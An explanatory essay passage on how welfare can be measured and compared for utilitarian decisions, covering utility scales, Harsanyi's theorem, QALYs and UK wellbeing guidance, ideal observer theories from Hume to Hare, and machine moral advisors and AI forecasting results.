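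People remember more of an experience than its worst moment and its ending. *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding mental task, found that average discomfort also helped to predict later ratings, as it had in the research on pain. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, a randomised trial that added a gentler ending to an exercise test, peak breathlessness explained 43 per cent of the variation in what people recalled, and how the test ended explained no further variation.

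These experiments cannot show which number measures welfare. A hedonist like Bentham would count the pain patients felt at the time, plus any later effects of the memory, such as less dread of the next examination. Someone who identifies welfare with how people judge their own lives might give the memory more weight.

### Scales and units

Numbers for welfare can carry different amounts of information, depending on the type of scale.

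| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose no information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any change that preserves the order | Places in a race |
| Cardinal | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding any number | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | All of this, and how many times larger one amount is than another | Multiplying by a positive number | Length in metres or feet |

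Watching someone choose between guaranteed outcomes gives only an ordinal scale. If Quentin prefers a concert to a film and a film to staying at home, we can score them 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. His choices don't show whether the film is closer in value to the concert or to staying at home.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get a cardinal scale from preferences among gambles. Suppose we score staying at home 0 and the concert 1, then offer Quentin a choice between the film for certain and a gamble between the concert and staying at home. If he is indifferent when the chance of the concert is 70 per cent, the film scores 0.7. They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain conditions, outcomes can be scored so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. One condition is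 that a person who prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when the alternative outcome is the same.

But 0 and 1 were arbitrary choices. Scores of 0, 14 and 20 describe Quentin's preferences equally well, because 14 is 70 per cent of 20. The theorem fixes his scale only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. It fixes Petra's scale separately in the same way, so it doesn't establish how his unit compares with hers.

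Suppose a program has to choose between two options, X and Y, that affect only Petra (P) and Quentin (Q).

| Option | P | Q | Total | Q with scale doubled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | 13 | 6 | 16 |
| Y | 4 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 18 |

X wins by 13 to 11 on the original numbers. If we double Q's scale, which fits his choices just as well, Y wins by 18 to 16, even though neither person's preferences have changed.

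Changing the zero makes no difference here, because adding 100 to both of Q's scores raises both totals by 100 and X still has the higher total. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that utilitarianism needs to compare only differences in welfare between people, not levels. We must know whether P loses more than Q gains in moving from X to Y, but we don't need to know which of them is better off. John Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off requires comparing levels but not differences.

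A rough comparison between people can be enough to rank two options. Suppose that in moving from X to Y, P loses 6 of her units and Q gains 4 of his. Y is better only if one of Q's units is worth more than 1.5 of P's. If we are confident that it is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 of P's, we can conclude that X is better without knowing the exact figure. The economist Amartya Sen developed this idea in 1970 under the name of partial comparability. Options whose order changes within the range remain unranked.

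### Robbins on value judgements

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) denied that science could supply even a rough ratio. He was attacking a common argument for redistribution, which holds that people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one should increase total welfare. Robbins accepted that each person values extra income less as their own income rises, but he argued that we can't infer from this whether a rich person values her last pound less than a poor person values his.

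Two observers who disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another can ask A or watch A choose. But Robbins thought no test could settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B might each claim to feel more, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. If a member of some caste said that his people got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could not prove him wrong, even if we found the claim hateful. Robbins concluded that such comparisons rest on conventional valuation, which makes them normative rather than scientific.

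Lionel Robbins wanted governments to keep the convention that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. He readily accepted it as convenient, and thought that modern societies built on any other assumption would be unstable. In a later comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

Harsanyi thought that economists and philosophers influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's welfare. Logical positivism treated untestable claims as meaningless. But a person with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can make a sensible guess about which friend would enjoy it most, and the guess is meaningful even if it is wrong.

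Harsanyi is more convincing about ordinary cases. Somebody screaming with a broken leg is almost certainly in more pain than somebody with a pinprick, which is a belief about pain, not a moral preference. But the same evidence doesn't show whether the leg is 50 or 80 times as bad, and a sum of welfare may depend on that figure. Robbins's caste example also mixes a factual question with a value judgement. Whether members of one caste feel more is the factual question, even if it is hard to answer. Utilitarians openly make the value judgement that equal amounts of feeling should count equally, whoever has them.

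### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told people to add up welfare but gave no reason for adding instead of combining the numbers in some other way. In 1955 Harsanyi offered a mathematical argument for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions for a fixed population:

1. The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
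2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that we can represent overall good as a sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, if we choose the scales suitably. By the third condition, two gambles that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on each person's expected utility. Now take two gambles and toss a fair coin to decide which one people get. Everyone's expected utility becomes the average of the two, and by the second condition so does overall value. A rule that always turns averages into averages in this way has to be a weighted sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

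W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of persons 1 to *n* and a₁ to aₙ are positive weights. The theorem does not fix the weights for any given set of scales. In the example of P and Q, weights of 1 and 1 favour X and weights of 1 and 2 favour Y, yet both pairs satisfy all three conditions. Greaves accepts this criticism. The theorem supports adding utilities, but it cannot show that a program has given two people equal weight until someone has compared their units.

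The conditions are also disputed. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second one. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who would benefit equally. Giving it to Ann produces the same expected total welfare as tossing a coin, but many people think the coin is better because it gives Bob a chance. The expected utility axioms rule out this preference, since both results of the toss are equally good. A utilitarian can reply that fairness matters only through its effects on welfare, but would then be assuming much of what the theorem is supposed to justify.

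In another argument, Harsanyi imagines an impartial observer who chooses between societies and has an equal chance of becoming any member of the one chosen. For P and Q, option X gives the observer an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5, and Y gives 5.5. But this calculation works only if P's 10 and Q's 3 are already on the same scale.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even to one person. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility comes from a ranking of gambles, and nothing guarantees that it rises in step with welfare. Suppose a cautious person's utility is the square root of their welfare. They will take a certain welfare of 36 (utility 6) over an even chance of 100 or 0 (expected utility 5), even though the gamble has an expected welfare of 50. Now compare two outcomes for two such people:

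| Outcome | Welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| B | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

Harsanyi's sum favours B, but a utilitarian who adds up welfare has to choose A. So the theorem could equally support a view that gives extra weight to the worse off. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark returned to the basis of the objection, that utilitarianism needs cardinal welfare while expected utility theory starts from an ordering. Sen called Harsanyi's argument about the observer "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense". According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without further examination, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

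Greaves answers that "welfare" had no precise cardinal meaning before decision theory, although the objection assumes it did. She thinks people who agreed on which lives were better could have measured the differences between them in several ways. On her view, Harsanyi chose one reasonable way to make the word precise, and the dispute is about what the word means. If she is right, the square-root example describes a real gap between utility and welfare only if somebody first says how to measure welfare independently. A programmer still has to choose a measure, and A and B show that the choice can reverse the result.

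### Proposals for a common scale

One simple proposal is to score each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. This prevents anyone from gaining influence by exaggerating. But it gives the same weight to someone choosing between two films as to someone whose life is at stake.

The result can also depend on options that nobody chooses. With only X and Y available, P scores them 1 and 0, Q scores them 0 and 1, and the options tie. Adding an option Z, worth −1 to P and 0.5 to Q on their original scales, changes P's scores to 1 for X, 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z. Q's scores are 0, 1 and 0.5. Y now wins with a total of 1.5, against 1 for X and 0.5 for Z.

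Harsanyi proposed an extended utility function, V(A, R), where A is a person's situation and R lists the psychological characteristics that explain their tastes, including the effects of genes, education and experience. If the list is complete, one function V covers everybody, and an observer can use it to estimate how much another person would gain in that person's own situation. Harsanyi conceded that our knowledge of V is very imperfect, especially for people whose culture is unlike our own. If a group claims to greatly enjoy esoteric abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

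People's choices alone are not enough evidence for V, because a version that doubles every score for people with Q's characteristics would fit those choices equally well. V therefore needs other evidence, such as reports, expressions or similarities between brains, and an assumption about how that evidence relates to amounts of welfare. Sensors that read emotion would supply more such evidence but would still require the assumption. JEREMY's scoring relied on a similar assumption when it gave everybody's "very pleasurable" the same 2 points.

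### What the numbers measure

The theory of welfare determines what the program has to measure. Hedonists need data about feelings. Preference theorists need to know what people want and how strongly, and may count a fulfilled wish as a benefit even if the person never learns of it. Objective-list theorists, who count goods such as friendship even for people who neither enjoy nor want them, need someone to write the list and weight its items.

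In an invented case, a dying novelist called Vera can have one of three kinds of care. Each column has a different scale, so the numbers can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

| Option | Pleasure minus pain | Strength of preference | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sedation | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Light sedation, time to finish her novel | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Light sedation, time with her estranged daughter | 1 | 2 | 8 |

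Heavy sedation scores highest on pleasure because it removes the most pain. Vera most wants to finish the novel, even though she won't live to see it published. The daughter comes first on the objective list because whoever wrote it gave family ties a high weight that Vera may not accept.

Real measurements can also lead to different choices. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) compares two ways of valuing sewer floods suffered by customers of the English company Anglian Water. Researchers estimated how much floods lowered people's life satisfaction, and separately asked customers to value reductions in flood risk.

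| Cost per property | From life satisfaction | From stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Suppose the company can prevent either one indoor flood or ten outdoor ones. The ten outdoor floods are worse when measured by life satisfaction (£163,750 against £145,220), but the indoor flood is worse when measured by stated preference (£101,500 against £72,000). The Treasury suggests that part of the difference arises because the life-satisfaction figures come from real floods and the stated-preference figures from hypothetical risks. It also warns that causes missing from the data may have affected the life-satisfaction estimates.

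### How public bodies calculate

Health services have used a common unit, the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), for decades. One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, and death counts as 0.

Suppose a patient would live for four years at a quality of 0.5 without an operation, which is 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs. The operation gives her a 90 per cent chance of ten years at a quality of 0.8 and a 10 per cent chance of dying at once. Its expected result is 0.9 × 10 × 0.8 = 7.2 QALYs, a gain of 5.2. If the operation costs £52,000, each QALY gained costs £10,000, which the health service can compare with the cost of a QALY from other treatments.

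The quality figures often come from time trade-off interviews. If people think ten years with a condition are as good as eight years in full health, the condition scores 0.8. A set of figures long used in Britain came from interviews with about 3,000 members of the public in the 1990s. Most of them had to imagine the conditions, as in Sidgwick's comparisons, and patients with a condition often rate it as less bad than the public does.

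QALYs solve the problem of P and Q by stipulating that a year in full health counts as 1 for everybody, however much each person enjoys it. This gives equal weight to equal gains in health. But saving someone whose years count as 0.6 because of a disability gains fewer QALYs than saving someone in full health for the same number of years, which many disabled people regard as discrimination.

The wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is a broader unit: a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury's 2021 guidance values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme raises a participant's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked in June 2026 whether the government would update this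 guidance. In reply, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, referred to the 2021 document and to a new edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's main manual for assessing policies.

The calculation relies on two assumptions, both stated in the guidance. A rise from 3 to 4 must be worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8, and a one-point rise must be worth the same for everyone. If Ann scores an ordinary good life as an 8 and Bob scores the same life as a 6, their scores can still be used, as long as a one-point rise is the same gain for both. But if Bob seldom uses the ends of the scale, a two-point rise for him may be as large a gain as a four-point rise for Ann, and the program will then undercount his gain.

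Small benefits, such as slightly safer roads, may be missed because HM Treasury warns that they are unlikely to show up in people's reported wellbeing. A scheme that raised the wellbeing of a million people by 0.001 points each for a year would produce 1,000 wellbeing-years, worth £13 million, but no ordinary survey could detect the change.

Cutting the money value of a wellbeing point from £13,000 to £5,000 would make the government spend less on wellbeing, but would not change which of two equally expensive programmes produced more of it, which depends on treating everyone's points as equal.

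Three civil servants from the departments for environment, transport and education wrote the guidance, with advice from academics and other officials. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains how they arrived at the £13,000. They set the low end of the range to fit the government's existing value for a QALY, and based the high end on estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. They also wanted a method that was easy to adopt, which is sensible for a government but is not evidence that the method measures welfare accurately.

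Officials also choose how much future benefits count. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) discounts effects on life and health by 1.5 per cent a year and most others by 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years. A health benefit 20 years away therefore counts for 74 per cent of its full value, and most other benefits for 50 per cent. *The Green Book* justifies the lower rate on the grounds that people value extra income less as they grow richer, but do not value extra years of life less. It also tells officials not to rely on any single summary figure, and leaves the final judgement to decision-makers.

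### Totals and averages

Whether a program maximises total or average welfare matters only when an act changes the number of people. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 8, and a policy would add five more people at 4 without affecting the first ten. The total rises from 80 to 100, but the average falls from 8 to about 6.7. A program that maximises the total adopts the policy, and one that maximises the average rejects it.

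Ranking outcomes by total welfare and ranking them by average welfare both have consequences that many people find hard to accept. By total welfare, 1,001 lives at 0.1 are better than ten lives at 10, because 100.1 is more than 100. Derek Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant. By average welfare, if everyone alive were suffering at −10, creating more people who suffered at −9 would be an improvement.

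The zero point, which made no difference for P and Q, also matters to the total when the number of people can change. If the scores of 8 and 4 are life-satisfaction ratings, and a life rated 5 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, then the first ten people have 3 each and the newcomers have −1 each, so the policy lowers the total from 30 to 25. A program can maximise total welfare in such a case only after somebody decides which rating counts as zero.

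## The ideal observer in utilitarian thought

Officials who compare life-satisfaction scores and people who follow Mill's secondary principles have limited knowledge and time. Philosophers have also imagined an ideal observer without these limits, who knows all the facts, is fully aware of everyone's experience and is impartial. On some theories, an act is right because such an observer would approve of it.

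### From Hume and Adam Smith to Firth

The Scottish philosopher David Hume compared right and wrong with colours. Harman (1986) explains the comparison in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*. On this view, an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light, even if it looks orange under a yellow lamp. Similarly, an act is wrong if it would displease impartial spectators who knew the facts, even if a biased crowd cheers it.

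A theory like this has to explain why the spectator cares. If spectators disapproved of acts because the acts were wrong, they would already need a standard of wrongness, and the theory would be circular. Hume's answer was sympathy. He thought imagining someone in pain is itself painful and imagining someone pleased is pleasant, so spectators with nothing at stake favour acts that make people happier. Harman says this account leads towards utilitarianism, though more towards rule utilitarianism, because thinking of one act brings to mind the typical effects of acts like it.

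Adam Smith thought sympathy worked differently. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), spectators imagine themselves in another person's situation and approve of his reaction if it matches the one they imagine having. If a man is distraught over a scratched knee, a bystander can know exactly how he feels without sympathising. The spectators' approval does not depend on adding up pleasures and pains. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe also denies that Smith's impartial spectator is a device for maximising utility.

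The American philosopher Roderick Firth used the spectator to define rightness in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his account, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which later writers usually take to be approval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists the observer's six traits.

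Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact. In a case of theft, it knows who took the money and what happened to everyone affected. The definition does not include knowledge that theft is wrong, since that would use rightness to define rightness. Firth also did not limit the observer's knowledge to morally relevant facts, because deciding which facts are relevant would require a moral view before the observer had judged anything.

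The ideal observer is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine all these facts vividly and use them all at once. If a famine killed 10,000 people, the observer would know this and also imagine each death as clearly as a witness at the bedside, while keeping the other 9,999 in mind.

The ideal observer is disinterested, so it doesn't favour a person or country just because of which one it is. It can still have general interests, such as an interest in everybody's happiness. It is also dispassionate, which Giubilini and Savulescu take to mean that no emotion affects it, not even compassion. But Firth's own examples were emotions directed at particular individuals, such as jealousy and personal hatred. If only emotions of that kind are excluded, the observer could feel equal compassion for everyone. Rankin (2010) argues in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* that the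 ideal judge has to be passionate, partly because passion gives people a motive to act.

The observer is consistent, so it reacts the same way whenever it considers the same facts. In all other respects it is normal, meaning like an average human being. In Firth's definition, its reaction to a famine therefore depends on what human beings are normally like. Knowledge, imagination and impartiality do not determine whether a being that contemplates a famine feels horror or nothing at all.

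Firth called any plausible description of the observer "a partial description of God", which makes it hard to see how people could use the theory. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) replies, as Bales did for act utilitarianism, that the theory provides a standard of rightness, not a decision procedure. To know the observer's verdict, people need only predict it, just as they can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation.

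Kawall also considers the worry that the observer might care about something nobody would guess, so that its verdict on a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He dismisses this because well-informed and virtuous people do not respond to such facts. His reply does not cover relevant facts that people cannot discover, such as an act's remote effects. Kawall regards our ignorance of those as a human limitation, not a fault in the theory.

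### What makes an observer utilitarian

Firth's six traits do not include maximising welfare. John Rawls pointed out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that an ideal observer might approve of exactly the societies that satisfied his own principles of justice, which are not utilitarian. To make the observer a utilitarian, we have to add equal sympathy with everyone and a rule for summing welfare.

Equal sympathy means that each person's pleasures and pains affect the observer as strongly as they affect that person. Disinterest does not guarantee this, because an observer could be impartial by caring about nobody.

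Sympathy does not supply the rule for summing welfare either. Suppose policy X gives Ann a welfare of 12 and Bob 2, while policy Y gives each of them 6. X has the higher total, 14 to 12, but an observer who sympathised with both might still prefer Y because Bob would be so badly off under X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality, on which people are impartial towards a group in some respect if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members benefit or suffer. The observer's preference is impartial by this definition, since the observer would still choose Y if Ann and Bob swapped places.

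Rawls described a spectator whose psychology would produce the sum. The spectator imagines being each person in turn, the imagined pains cancel some of the imagined pleasures, and the strength of its approval is the feeling left over. It would approve of X with a strength of 14 and Y with 12. But its feelings add up only because Rawls described them that way. A utilitarian who builds the rule of adding into the observer cannot use the observer's approval as evidence for that rule.

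### Hare's archangel and the prole

R. M. Hare tried to avoid this circle in *Moral Thinking*. According to a London Review of Books review, also titled *Moral Thinking*, he thought the logic of moral words was enough to lead to utilitarianism, without any appeal to moral intuitions.

One of Hare's examples is a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. If the driver judges that he ought to move it, he must accept the same judgement about any case exactly like this one, including one where he is the cyclist and has the cyclist's preferences. Hare held that the driver does not fully know what the cyclist's position is like unless he forms a preference, as strong as the cyclist's, about what should happen if he were in it. The driver then has both preferences himself, so he can weigh them as he would two conflicting wishes of his own.

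Suppose, using invented numbers, that the driver's wish to park has a strength of 7 and the cyclist's wish to have the bicycle left alone has a strength of 3. The driver should move the bicycle. If parking meant moving five bicycles, and each owner objected with a strength of 3, the objections would add up to 15 and the driver should park elsewhere.

This turns a comparison between people into one within a single person, but the result is correct only if the driver imagines the other preferences at their true strength. A driver who hates conflict might imagine the cyclist's annoyance as an 8. Hare's method defines a correct comparison but gives the driver no way to check his own.

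Hare imagined a being, the archangel, who would never make this mistake. It has superhuman knowledge, thinks at superhuman speed and has no bias towards itself or its friends. It can go through this reasoning for everyone affected and reach the answer at once, so it needs no rules. The prole, a name Hare took from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, is at the other extreme. It cannot think this way at all and has to learn moral rules from other people. Hare thought everyone resembles both, to different degrees and at different times.

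People should therefore think at two levels. At the intuitive level, they follow rules they have learned, such as not stealing. At the critical level, they reason as much like an archangel as they can. *Two-level utilitarianism*, an encyclopedia article, explains that Hare called for critical thinking when rules conflict and when a case is so unusual that the rules may not fit it. He also wanted people to use critical thinking in calmer moments to choose the rules.

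Mill had already said much of this about secondary principles. Hare adds a test for choosing them by asking what rules an archangel would want beings like us to have learned. A rule against lying, for example, can pass this test even if the archangel would often break it, because the archangel can spot the exceptions and people often can't.

Hare also used the two levels to defend utilitarianism against a familiar kind of counterexample. In one, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people find this appalling, even when told that nobody will find out and that total welfare will rise. Hare replied that our intuitions suit the real world, where surgeons make mistakes and secrets get out, and are no guide to cases where those things cannot happen. This explains why a utilitarian would want surgeons to be appalled. But surgeons would also be appalled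 if killing the patient were simply wrong, so the reply weakens the counterexample without supporting utilitarianism.

McDonough (1992) argues in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* that rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people would have to use critical thinking very frequently. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 rules form 190. Rules save less time the more often they conflict in practice.

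*Two-level utilitarianism* reports another objection, that Hare's theory undermines commitment to the rules. A person who keeps promises only because doing so usually works out well may easily break one when it becomes inconvenient. Hare wanted moral education to make people deeply reluctant to break good rules, even when critical thinking seemed to favour breaking them. This reluctance would help stop people from breaking rules because of bad reasoning, but it would sometimes also stop them when their reasoning was good.

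### Observers who disagree

Richard Brandt found much to like in Firth's theory. It explains, for instance, why people seek advice from those who are knowledgeable and impartial, and why they give up opinions formed out of ignorance or self-interest. But he doubted that all ideal observers would react alike.

Brandt had studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and the adults he spoke to saw little wrong in it. He could not trace their attitude to any belief that birds do not feel pain. If people can agree on the facts and still react differently, so might two ideal observers, since people from very different cultures can be "normal in all other respects".

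On Firth's definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove. If observers disagree about the game with the birds, the act is therefore neither right nor wrong. Thomas Carson accepted this kind of result. Ben-Moshe reports that Carson thought the theory falls between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism if ideal observers agree about some moral questions but not others. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, cites his own earlier argument that there is no reason to expect ideal observers to disagree. The Hopi case is some reason to expect disagreement, though not a strong one, because nobody in it had anything like an omnipercipient awareness of what the birds felt.

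A utilitarian can remove most of the disagreement by giving every observer the same rule for summing. But the observers would also need the same theory of welfare. An observer who added up pleasure would choose different care for Vera, the dying novelist, than one who added up satisfied preferences.

### One spectator and many persons

Rawls objected that a spectator who adds up everyone's pleasures and pains treats society as though it were one person. A man may sensibly accept 5 units of pain at the dentist's today to avoid 8 next month, because he is the one who benefits. The sympathetic spectator would likewise accept 5 units of pain for Ann to spare Bob 8, because it feels both people's pain, but Ann gets nothing in return. Rawls spoke of organising everyone's desires into "one coherent system of desire", a phrase Ben-Moshe quotes. He concluded that utilitarianism does not take the distinction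 between persons seriously.

Rawls suggested that a benevolent person instead imagine dividing into all the members of a society, each with a separate life and memories. He thought that someone facing this would not accept a miserable life for one of those people in return for gains to the others.

Utilitarians reply that they can add up people's welfare without mistaking them for one person, just as an engineer can add up the electricity two households use without thinking they are one household. Hare argued that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests is a way of taking each person seriously. This answers the charge of confusion, but Ann still suffers a loss for which nothing compensates her. The archangel would know whose pain was whose and would impose the loss anyway. Rawls and Hare could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether Bob's gain justifies Ann's loss.

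An observer can be impartial without the merging of people into one person that Rawls objected to. On Ben-Moshe's reading, Adam Smith's spectator does this by comparing people's interests as each of them sees their own situation.

### Whether one mind could compare every life

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could have the knowledge these theories require. They were criticising the view that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she knew what each life open to her was like. Their doubts apply even more strongly to an observer who has to compare everybody's lives.

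Sobel asked how a fully informed person would get this knowledge. If she experienced the lives one after another, her memories of earlier lives would affect how she experienced later ones. For instance, a typical Amish life is partly shaped by not having lived in other ways, so somebody who remembered a career in a big city could not experience it as an Amish person does. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then have to judge the lives from a single point of view, which might not be fair to all of them.

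Rosati argued that what a life is like depends on the character of the person living it. A party that delights a sociable person may exhaust a shy one, and nobody can be both at once. An observer that switched between characters would still need some character of its own when it compared them, and that character could influence the verdict.

A hedonist can reply that no single mind would need to hold all the lives together. If welfare consists of feelings, an instrument like Edgeworth's hedonimeter could measure each life as it was lived, and the observer would only have to compare the numbers. But this requires a common scale, and one reason for imagining the observer was to make comparisons without already having one. The reply is also unavailable to anyone who thinks the observer's preference is what makes one life better than another, because then there is nothing to measure until the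 observer has compared the lives.

### Facts and the standard for weighing them

Hare came close to the view that anyone fully aware of other people's experience would thereby have the right standard. According to the library summary of Hare (1981), we must have impartial sympathy for other people if we fully understand their predicaments and universalise our preferences.

A skilled torturer seems to be a counterexample to the idea that understanding other people's feelings produces equal concern for them, since he may know exactly what his victim feels and use that knowledge to make the pain worse. Hare could answer that a torturer who fully imagined being the victim would want the pain to stop in that imagined case. But this gives him a reason to stop only if he is willing to make a moral judgement that covers both positions. Hare admitted that a person can consistently refuse to make moral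 judgements at all, so even on his theory, understanding does not produce equal concern by itself.

Kawall (2012), in *Meaningful Lives, Ideal Observers, and Views from Nowhere*, makes the related complaint that philosophers who appeal to "the viewpoint of the universe" do not adequately describe the character of the being who has it. He proposes a virtuous observer, but someone then has to say which traits are virtues.

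A person can therefore be wrong about the facts while holding the right standard, or the reverse. Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns felt little pain. A doctor who gave every patient's pain equal weight could have done this, and better evidence would have changed what he did. But more evidence that hens suffer would not change the mind of a farmer who already knows this and thinks their suffering does not count.

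A machine could have either fault. Better sensors could correct a program that underestimated newborns' pain, but a program that assigned hens' suffering zero weight would give the same answer however accurately it measured that suffering. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that perception cannot supply the weights, and the artificial moral advisor they propose would get its moral criteria from people.

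## How close machines with advanced perception come to the ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu thought software could do much of the ideal observer's work while people kept control of its values. They begin with everyday examples of people who have a moral standard but lack the time and information to apply it. Someone who cares about the environment has an empty cup to throw away but doesn't know whether it is recyclable or where the bin's contents go. Someone who wants free-range eggs chooses a box by the picture on it.

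Their artificial moral advisor would collect the information, model the situation, check each option against the user's moral criteria and recommend the option that fits them best. It would work like a phone app that finds cheap restaurants nearby, except that the user could also ask for one that serves no factory-farmed meat. Few people can state their moral theory, so the advisor would ask how they judge various cases and infer their rules from the answers. If the user were a strict utilitarian, it would calculate expected utilities and base its advice only on them.

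Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, whereas the advisor has to decide which facts to collect and relies on the user's values to decide. Its advice is therefore conditional ("if these are your principles, go to that restaurant"), and two users in the same situation may get opposite answers. It is impartial only if its user wants it to be. To limit how far users' values can shape the advice, Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that a panel of experts install "moral filters", which would stop the advisor from telling anyone to kill or steal.

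A utilitarian might object to the filters, since they would block advice to kill one person even where that would save many. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that such cases are very rare, and that people could decide them without the advisor. The way the advisor selects facts is a bigger problem because it affects everyday choices. A shopper who asks only about fair wages never hears how the hens lived, although this might have changed what he asked about. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will lead people to rethink their principles, but an advisor that selects facts according to their current principles will surprise them less often.

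The statistician I. J. Good had earlier suggested giving the machine a larger role. In "Ethical Machines" (1982), he imagined feeding it many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, along with discussions of ethics. The machine would then formulate one or more consistent theories and work out what they imply. Good thought an ultra-intelligent machine, meaning one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task, should be able to do this. But if several consistent theories fitted the examples, someone would still have to choose between them. And if most of the examples came from people who ignored the interests of hens, the theories might leave those interests out too.

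In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose combining principles with learning from examples, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as their test case. They want the result to avoid the ignorance, confusion and bias that distort human judgements, which would bring it close to an ideal observer.

### Forecasting

Machines have advanced most clearly on one of the ideal observer's traits, knowledge. ForecastBench, a continuing test of predictions about real events, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large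 language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

Nine months later, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

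The human forecasts in this comparison are old. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Half of the questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see a recent market price for each of these. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that price. On an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50 per cent scores 50, repeating the price scores 70.9, the superforecasters score 75.6 and Cassi's system scores 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. So the best system matches expert humans,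 but on these questions both improve only a little on the market price.

Live contests give similar results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that human professionals beat the bots in four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though chance could explain one of the leads. But in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. Its questions, on topics such as oil prices and data-centre laws, covered events at most four months ahead.

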